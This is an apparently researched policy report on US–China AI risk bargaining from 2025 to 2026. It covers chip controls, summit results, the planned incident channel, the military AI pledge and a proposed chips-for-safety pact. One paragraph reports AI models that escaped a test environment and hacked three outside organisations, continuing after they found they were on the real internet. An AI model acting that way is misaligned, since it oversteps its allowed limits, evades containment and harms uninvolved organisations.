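# Prospects for a US–China AI risk deal under leader-to-leader bargaining

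## Background: AI risk, chip controls and deal-making between leaders

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). They are rivals, but they share some of the dangers it creates. An AI risk deal is any agreement between the two governments that aims to reduce those dangers, from a standing dialogue to limits that each side can verify. Since Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they have managed relations largely through personal summits and exchanges of concessions. AI entered that bargaining late, but by November 2026 the two governments had a dialogue, a planned line for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a reported pledge on military AI. Former officials and analysts disagree about whether this kind of diplomacy can produce a real AI risk deal or will only trade computer chips for commercial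 gains.

### What a deal might guard against

Cyberattack is the most immediate danger. AI models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The competition took place before the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found flaws that experts had missed for decades. A criminal gang could, for example, use such a model to attack the payment systems of several banks at once.

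Terrorists and other non-state groups might also use AI to make weapons. A small cell with no trained biologist could ask a model for laboratory instructions to grow a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would still hinder such a group.

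Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A minor precursor came to light in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked three outside organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar case the week before. Anthropic's models were taking part in a hacking exercise and had wrongly been told in their prompt that they had no internet access. The company found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but the older models kept going after they had gathered evidence that they were on the real internet.

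Military accidents are a different problem, because they grow out of the rivalry itself. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argues that AI gives armed forces less time to make decisions and so raises the risk that a system starts a conflict nobody wanted. For example, a system monitoring radar over the Taiwan Strait might mistake an exercise for an attack and recommend a strike, leaving the officer in charge two minutes to disagree. To prevent such accidents, each government would have to limit its own forces, which it would not have to do to keep a model away from terrorists.

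### Chips, and what China holds in return

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers use specialised chips to train it on very large amounts of data, and they need chips again to run it whenever someone uses it. Running models now takes more chips because newer models do extra computation to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Chips are the ingredient that Washington can most easily withhold, because they are physical goods that don't cross borders as easily as ideas and software, and because one American company, Nvidia, dominates the design of the best ones.

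Estimates of how much this holds China back differ. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and advocates tighter controls, estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. He puts China's models eight months behind and thinks tighter controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the top US model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a public ranking. Arena doesn't measure computing power, so a country can come close on it while lacking the chips to serve its models to hundreds of millions of people.

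US export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for it. The modern version dates from October 2022. Its chip restrictions limit what Chinese developers can buy today, while its tool restrictions limit what Chinese factories can make later. McGuire lists three ways the controls fall short: smuggling through third countries, renting chips remotely through cloud services, and purchases that the rules still allow.

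Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in mid-2025, separates "foundational" controls, which aim to hold down China's own chip production, from "transactional" ones, which give Washington something to bargain with. Limits on chipmaking machines are foundational. The administration's 2025 restriction on chip-design software, imposed during a trade fight and then dropped, is a clear example of a transactional control. But officials can change how they describe a control after imposing it. Trump officials later said a ban on one Nvidia chip had been meant for bargaining from the start.

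China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. Since April 2025, China has required case-by-case licences to export seven of these metals. Beijing held back licences that year, which threatened production lines around the world. Rhodium Group sees the later American retreat on chips as partly a response to that pressure.

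In October 2025 Beijing added five more elements to its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States has long done with semiconductors. It then suspended these newer rules, but kept the April licences in force, as part of the trade truce agreed around the Busan meeting, in which the two sides suspended tariffs, rare-earth controls and export rules. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension by only two months, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

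Each government can hurt the other's industry by delaying licences, and can stop the harm just as quickly by granting them. This makes licences convenient to bargain with. In a "chips for trade" bargain, the United States eases chip controls in return for purchases, minerals or tariff relief, with no safety commitment. In a "chips for safety" bargain, it eases them in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Both are forms of issue linkage, which joins separate issues in one negotiation so that a side can accept a loss on one in exchange for a gain on another.

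### Summit bargains and arms control

In transactional leader diplomacy, two leaders exchange specific concessions at a summit and officials work out the detailed terms afterwards. In arms control, specialists normally negotiate definitions, counting rules and inspection rights first, sometimes for years, and then the leaders sign the finished text.

The order of drafting and announcement matters because it determines when disagreements emerge. If experts draft first, they have to settle what counts as a "serious AI incident" before anyone signs. If leaders announce first, that argument moves to a working group with less authority and less of the leaders' attention. This is a small problem for tariffs, since a tariff rate is a number, but a promise to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands contains at least three terms that someone must define.

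Leaders do have the power to push a deal through, which experts lack. McGuire, who worked on US–Russia arms control at the State Department, points out that nuclear talks with Moscow produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nine months after the crisis, the two governments had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They already had the expertise, but their leaders reached agreement only once the crisis had frightened them.

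Arms control also suits AI badly in some respects. Sullivan notes that inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles, and that the same AI model may both speed up medical research and help to kill people. In the United States, competing private companies build the models, so a government that signs a limit is making a promise about firms it does not run.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It also came out of a summit, at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that their experts should meet. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led a US team that also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the department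 for North America and Oceania at China's Foreign Ministry, led a team drawn from his own ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. They also complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not publicly explain what they meant. The Chinese statement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to lead AI governance and objected to US "restrictions and pressure" in the field. The two sides reached no agreement and held no second meeting.

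American accounts of the talks are mostly blunt. McGuire says Washington sent leading technical experts to set out the gravest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats to complain about chip controls. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tells nearly the same story and concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. Sullivan is milder, saying the talks produced no significant results but did identify risks that needed more work.

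The official record supports part of this. Beijing did protest about chips, and a diplomat did lead its team. Geopolitechs, written by a former international lawyer familiar with the Chinese side of the debate, adds that China handles global AI negotiations through its arms control department but assigned the Geneva meeting to the department that deals with America. That suggests Beijing saw the meeting more as a matter of US–China relations than as a safety discussion. But "diplomats" is too simple a description of the delegation, because the White House's list shows that it also included the science ministry and the internet regulator.

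Most of the detailed accounts of Geneva are American, and two of these three come from officials of the administration that held the talks. McGuire also uses the story to argue for tighter chip controls. Chinese writers describe the talks more favourably. Xu and Sun (2024) called them a "crucial step" in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, and Fudan University blames the lack of a second round on the change of US administration in January 2025. That change explains only part of the delay, since Biden still had five months in office when Sullivan told reporters in Beijing in August 2024 about work towards another round (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

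### Five levels of agreement

"A deal on AI" can mean almost anything, so it helps to sort agreements by what they would oblige a government to do.

| Level | What a government must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Send officials to meet and exchange views | Geneva, May 2024 |
| Notification of incidents | Warn the other side promptly of a serious AI incident | The incident channel planned in September 2026 |
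| Stated norm | Declare what it will or will not do, and keep to it, without having to prove it | The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| Reciprocal restraint | Hold back from something it could do, as long as the other side does the same | Hypothetical: both forbid the release of models that fail a bioweapons test |
| Verified limits | Accept a set limit and let someone outside check it | Hypothetical: a cap on computing power for training, with inspection of data centres |

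A US–China AI dialogue requires little of either government and can be useful even if it never makes anyone safer. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, values it as a way to see where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The existence of a dialogue is therefore not enough to show progress on risk, even if either government presents it that way.

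Notification is difficult because a government can only pass on what it knows. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and none of the organisations that its models hacked had noticed. Many governments have no reliable way to collect reports of such incidents from companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on measures such as reporting incidents and near misses.

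The only stated US–China norm on AI dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate. It does not require either government to show the other anything about its command systems.

Reciprocal restraint is the first level at which a government gives up something it might want, and it requires a common standard. Two governments cannot both block models that fail a safety test until they agree on the test, and Singer describes the existing tests as nascent and largely unstandardised. Each side would also have to judge from its own intelligence whether the other was complying. Under verified limits, inspectors would check compliance instead, but McGuire considers any AI agreement with China impossible to verify. Tracking chips may partly solve this problem, since chips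 are easier to count than algorithms. A bill in Congress in 2025 would have required chipmakers to confirm that each exported AI chip stayed at its authorised destination, though inspectors could not tell from a chip's location which model it was running.

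## What the leaders agreed on AI, from Busan to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. AI came up only briefly at the first meeting. After the third, in Washington in September 2026, both governments published statements of the results, and each had a separate item on AI. Those two statements are the firmest evidence of what the leaders agreed. Much of the rest comes from interviews, speeches and press briefings, where one side can describe an understanding without the other confirming it.

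### Busan, October 2025

The meeting in Busan on 30 October 2025 was almost entirely about trade. The United States halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, along with a rule that extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls and promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes a year for the next three years. Negotiators had settled the outline in Kuala Lumpur the weekend before.

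In his published remarks, Xi listed AI among the fields where he thought cooperation looked promising, along with illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's fact sheet covered soybeans and gallium in detail but had no item on AI. Xi's remark committed neither government to anything, and Washington didn't publicly take it up.

Busan mattered for AI mainly because it led to more meetings. Trump, who had billed the meeting as the "G2", agreed to visit Beijing in April 2026 and invited Xi to the United States. China was also due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that November, and the United States was due to host the G20 summit in Miami in December. By February 2026, Finviz was reporting that the two leaders might meet up to four times that year. Each meeting gave officials a deadline for having something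 to announce. The trade truce lasted only a year, so it would come up for renewal in the middle of these meetings.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit took place on 13–15 May, a month later than planned. This time American officials talked freely about AI, though mostly on television. On 14 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and "set up a protocol" on best practices, according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead* (2026). The aim was to stop non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models. Trump told Bret Baier of Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails, MEXC reported.

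Bessent credited the talks to American strength and doubted that China would be discussing AI with Washington if China were ahead. He said Washington would start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

The White House's fact sheet on the visit did not mention an AI dialogue. But Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said after the visit that the two presidents had held productive talks on AI and had decided to begin a discussion between their governments. MEXC noted that the White House had not confirmed this.

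Bessent described a leading power writing rules for others to adopt, while Guo described two great AI powers that had to develop and regulate the technology together. Beijing may have been keener to announce a dialogue because it valued one as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China's approach in 2024 in those terms. The talks began in September, which bore out Guo's central claim. Bessent's "protocol" did not appear by that name in the texts that followed.

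Arranging the first session took four months. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead AI talks with China in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The White House and the Treasury did not answer the Washington Examiner's questions about the plan (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier AI model. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also expected limited results, but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important start.

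Some Chinese experts had similar hopes. The newsletter AI Safety China quoted a Tsinghua University scholar who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She proposed narrow steps, including exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. On 3 September Xiao (2026), also at Tsinghua, called it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

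### New York, September 2026

The talks finally took place in New York on 19–20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. A Xinhua report published by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase diplomats use for almost any meeting that ends without an open dispute.

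Trade officials ran the AI session as part of a wider negotiation. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That round also covered tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards, and an extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement.

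According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the 2024 Geneva channel, run by diplomats and national security officials, did not continue after the change of administration. Tariff negotiators ran its replacement, at least at the start. Having the same people handle both subjects would make it easier to trade a safety promise for a tariff cut, though it doesn't show that anyone did so.

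### The Washington texts

Xi's state visit ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. The White House published the results late on Friday night in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

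| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What the two countries did | "established" it | agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
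| Incidents | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The two passages match almost sentence for sentence. Officials most likely agreed on the wording beforehand, and each government then used its own name for the technology. That makes the dialogue and the incident channel the best-documented AI results of the series of summits. The phrase "next exchange" also makes sense if the one in New York counts as the first.

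The difference in dates is small. "By November" could mean October, while the Chinese version specifies November, but under either wording the two sides should have met again by 30 November.

The difference in names is odder. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", a term Trump adopted because he disliked the older one. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Yet the State Council used "AI" throughout its text the next day, as did the official news agency, Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The name makes no practical difference, since both governments mean the same technology. But even if Xi did accept the new term, his government's text did not reflect the agreement that the White House had reported on behalf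 of both sides.

Neither passage defines an incident. Stan and Berkowitz both pointed this out within days of the summit, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The American proposal in New York had at least set a threshold, covering incidents that threatened national security, but the agreed text has none. The trade terms were more specific. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each country was to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods.

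On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by Chinese state media and close to the negotiations, cited the very short time available and said the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Its article appears in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"). In transactional diplomacy between leaders, work on specific issues usually follows the leaders' agreement.

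The leaders' own remarks in Washington added little. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to a second ChinaTechNews.com report, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing sounded warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

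The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months and agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The memorandum covers military crises generally and is separate from the AI incident channel. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in the summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AI Dialogue fits that description on paper, but it will become an institution only if it keeps meeting.

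### Preparing for November

In its 2 October article, Yuyuan Tantian listed three directions for the next round of talks. The two sides could discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They could agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. They could also place AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. The article was state-media commentary, not an official agenda, but it drew on conversations with people involved in the talks. The third direction is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios had written a few days earlier.

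On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue mechanism hold its first meeting?"). Her answer implies that the Foreign Ministry, which led the Chinese team in Geneva, is not running this dialogue.

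Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The channel would let either country tell the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

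This went further than the September texts. The leaders had agreed only to exchange views, whereas testing before release is a specific subject on which two governments might one day share standards. The word "serious" also brought back something like a threshold. But Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

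On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a much more reserved account. After a G7 meeting, a reporter asked him whether there had been serious discussions with China on AI guardrails since the last summit. Rubio said he knew of conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, and he called the subject a work in progress, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He added, "We've heard their perspective, they've heard ours." Both accounts can be true, since the Treasury had an agenda and the State Department, which does not lead the dialogue, had no result to report. Together they show that the channel was still a plan six weeks after the Washington summit.

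### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit, three days after Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had talked about SI and that both had a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, but "we didn't get into the definition". This account comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

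The agreement was less firm than the headline suggests. By Trump's own description, the leaders agreed that some guardrails would be good but did not discuss what they would be. A guardrail could be a test that every developer must run, a ban on giving models control of certain weapons, or a promise to keep talking. Trump told the APEC audience the same day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. He can hold both views, since "minimum" guardrails could fall well short of strong regulation, but together they give officials very little to draft from.

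The next day Bessent reported something more substantial. In an interview with CNBC he counted an understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the pledge in three ways, and they do not cover the same ground:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
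- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would require a person to take part whenever an AI system picks a target for a single drone. The third would let that drone choose its own target if a person had ordered the operation. A government would have to decide which of the three versions it had accepted before it could comply. The later two are narrower and resemble each other, so they may be closer to what the presidents discussed, but that is a guess based on a television interview.

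The report relies on Bessent's word and quotes no Chinese official. This is reason for some caution, because the US government also spoke for both sides in the naming episode. Xi had at least raised the subject himself, when he spoke of human control in Washington two months earlier. The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate and concerned a single decision. The Shenzhen pledge covers much more of what armed forces do, and it became public through a cabinet member's television interview the day after the summit.

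### Did the November round take place?

There is no confirmation that the exchange planned for November took place. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, in a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what should come next?"). The article, by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had put that subject on his list two weeks earlier, and Abiri evidently did not consider it settled.

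The presidents touched on AI in Shenzhen, but that should not count as the missing round, because the September texts set up a separate dialogue between governments with its own schedule. The round may have taken place quietly at the end of the month, since Rubio's remark about technical conversations shows that some contacts were not public. But Beijing had announced the New York session within days. The trade side of the bargain was visibly keeping to a timetable: the new Board of Trade, which handles the tariff cuts, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance. If the AI round did slip, both governments missed the only deadline they had set for themselves on AI.

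### How far up the five levels

Sorting these results by what they oblige a government to do gives a modest picture.

| Result | Evidence | Level | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a field for cooperation (Busan) | Xi's remarks | None | Overtaken by later talks |
| Decision to begin government talks (Beijing) | Chinese Foreign Ministry | Dialogue | Carried out in New York in September |
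| AI Dialogue (Washington) | Matching texts | Dialogue | November round unconfirmed |
| Incident channel (Washington) | Matching texts | Notification of incidents | Planned |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech | Dialogue | Expected |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Trump's interview | None until someone defines them | Undefined |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent's interview | Stated norm | Reported by the US side |

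Two of these placements are open to argument. The exchange on testing is for now only a subject for conversation, since Bessent described no obligation for either side to run a test or to hold back a model that fails one. Some might still see it as a step towards reciprocal restraint, because a government that learns how the other tests its models could later require the same tests at home.

The military pledge belongs at the level of a stated norm, even though each country would be giving up a kind of weapon or a speed of response that it could otherwise have. Bessent did not make either side's restraint conditional on the other's, and he mentioned no way for either to judge the other's conduct.

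The stronger commitments are less well documented. Both governments put the dialogue and the channel in writing, which oblige them to meet and to send warnings. The evidence for the pledge that would limit what an army does is one official's account, whose wording changed from sentence to sentence. None of the results amounts to reciprocal restraint or verified limits.

### Miami in December

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Rubio expected AI to come up there. Stan reported that Washington has asked the G20 as a body not to govern AI, so any result would probably have to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

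They will also have trade terms to settle. The final list of tariff cuts is still open, and the future of the truce, which now expires in January 2027, also seems undecided. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected a decision in Miami. Reuters is the better source, and Bessent gave no specifics on trade after the Shenzhen meeting that would contradict it. If the truce lapses, tariffs and rare-earth controls could return within weeks, so both delegations have a strong reason to deal with it before the incident channel, which has no published deadline.

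## The case for a wider bargain that includes chips and safety

The AI results of 2026 required neither government to give up much. Beijing would probably want something in return for a larger concession, such as ending the free release of powerful models. Supporters of a wider bargain think Washington could offer to ease its chip controls.

### Mallaby's proposal

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest version of the argument. He backed the chip controls in January 2023, when it seemed plausible that they would keep China away from frontier AI. He came to doubt them after spending eight days in four Chinese cities in March 2026, talking to researchers and technology companies. In May he told The Wire China that the controls slow China a bit but have left it only six months behind. He would not give them up unilaterally, but he thought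 loosening or removing them "would be a trade worth considering" if that was the "sweetener" that secured an agreement on AI safety.

In return he wants China to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers make the best ones. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the model off. When attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a large cyberattack in Mexico, the two companies cut off the attackers' access, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model.

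Under Mallaby's pact, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow dangerous ones to be released as open weights. The two would then press all other countries to join. In an interview that June, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he added that, as an incentive, any country with a responsible AI safety institute would get its own "kill switch" for the AI it uses, rather than having to depend on one in America. The pact counts as reciprocal restraint on the five-level scale.

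The idea of using AI exports as leverage is older than Mallaby's proposal. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of leverage" that would use these exports to extract concessions, and counted promoters of international safety standards among the strategy's supporters. Critics who reject the trade outright include the Carnegie Endowment (2026) and the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

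Mallaby's case holds only if the controls have failed to stop China, China wants relief from them enough to make concessions, the pact would give Washington something it could not get without concessions of its own, and Trump can deliver on the deal.

### How far the controls have failed

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington kept tightening export controls. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Traffic partly reflects price, so it is weaker evidence of capability than the shrinking gap.

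Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains how Chinese developers coped with the controls without relying only on smuggled chips. DeepSeek, for example, got more out of the chips it had by managing memory better and training on synthetic data.

The main objection is that comparing models leaves out the computing power behind them. According to Foreign Affairs, US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. McGuire made this argument to Mallaby in a debate published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The best chip from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply a seventeenfold gap in two years. McGuire said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to train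 a frontier model in a reasonable time.

Mallaby replies that even a 15-month gap only postpones the day when a Chinese lab gives everyone a model as capable as Mythos. This is a good answer for the danger he cares about most, because a criminal gang doesn't need the best model in the world, only one that can break into a bank. But it is a poor answer to McGuire's worry about military and economic competition, where the size of the lead matters.

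Mallaby also suggests that a stronger China might be stabilising, because the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. A single case from 1945 is weak evidence for giving a rival more computing power, but the proposal does not depend on it.

### Whether China would pay for relief

The less the chip controls hurt China, the less it should concede to have them lifted. This is the most awkward problem for Mallaby's argument, which starts from the claim that the controls have failed. There is some evidence that Beijing places little value on relief from them. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, but by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought any because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported signs that Beijing felt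 less urgency about the controls as China pushed for self-sufficiency.

The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, though, so China's refusal of it is weak evidence of what China would give for better ones. Mark Beall, formerly the Pentagon's director of AI strategy, met Communist Party advisers and lab directors in Beijing before the May summit. He writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that they always complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to computing, then about blacklists of companies. McGuire adds that Chinese developers keep saying they are short of computing power. Chinese companies seem to want the chips even though their government wants an industry that can manage without them.

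William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft at Texas A&M University, offers a way to judge how much leverage a control gives. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, sets out his three conditions:

- The target needs the product more than the government withholding it does.
- The target cannot easily get it elsewhere.
- The demand is small enough for the target to grant.

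Andrade thinks the tariffs and export controls of the past decade met none of these conditions. Advanced chips meet them better today, because China needs the chips more than America needs the sales, and no other country sells anything as good. But smuggling, rented computing and Huawei's progress weaken the second condition, so the chips lose value as a bargaining offer while Washington withholds them. It is hard to say whether a demand to close China's best open models is small enough for China to grant, though it is certainly smaller than a demand that China stay permanently behind.

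### What Washington would be buying

No government wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen. If the pact is in China's own interest, Washington shouldn't have to make concessions to get it, and McGuire made roughly this point in the debate. China may already be restricting its models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

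When an interviewer at The Wire China also asked about this, Mallaby answered that China might restrict a Mythos-like model at home but allow the export of an open-weight version, because the damage would fall on Western networks. That is possible, but it seems at odds with his optimism about Chinese concern for safety. He readily admits that this optimism rests on about 30 conversations, mostly with academics and people in technology companies. The man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything except accelerating.

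There is a better reason to expect China to ask for something in return. According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Chinese policymakers value open-weight AI as a way to upgrade industry and blunt the effect of US chip controls. If China stopped releasing its best models as open weights while the controls stayed in place, it would lose part of its defence against them. Easing the controls would both reduce that loss and compensate China for it, whereas a deal on soybeans or aircraft could only compensate.

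Triolo also argues for restraint, warning in Domino Theory that a stricter strategy of denying China technology will make technical safety talks harder. The record supports this only in part, since the New York talks went ahead in September with the controls in force. China evidently did not need relief from the controls to hold talks, but it might still require relief before making concessions.

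The pact would also bind Washington, and Mallaby's critics could make more of this than they do. US authorities already use export controls to decide which American models companies may release, according to Tech Policy Press, so part of the system the pact would need exists. But McGuire points out that limits on publishing open-weight models raise free speech problems under the US constitution. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, and compulsory review before release could fairly be called strong regulation.

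### A president free to make the deal

In April 2025, well before AI became a summit topic, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Trump's transactional style might make cooperation possible. They wrote that his first-term deals rested more on shared interests than on shared values. A president who doesn't insist on a liberal international order can reach an agreement with Beijing on one danger without first resolving disputes over human rights.

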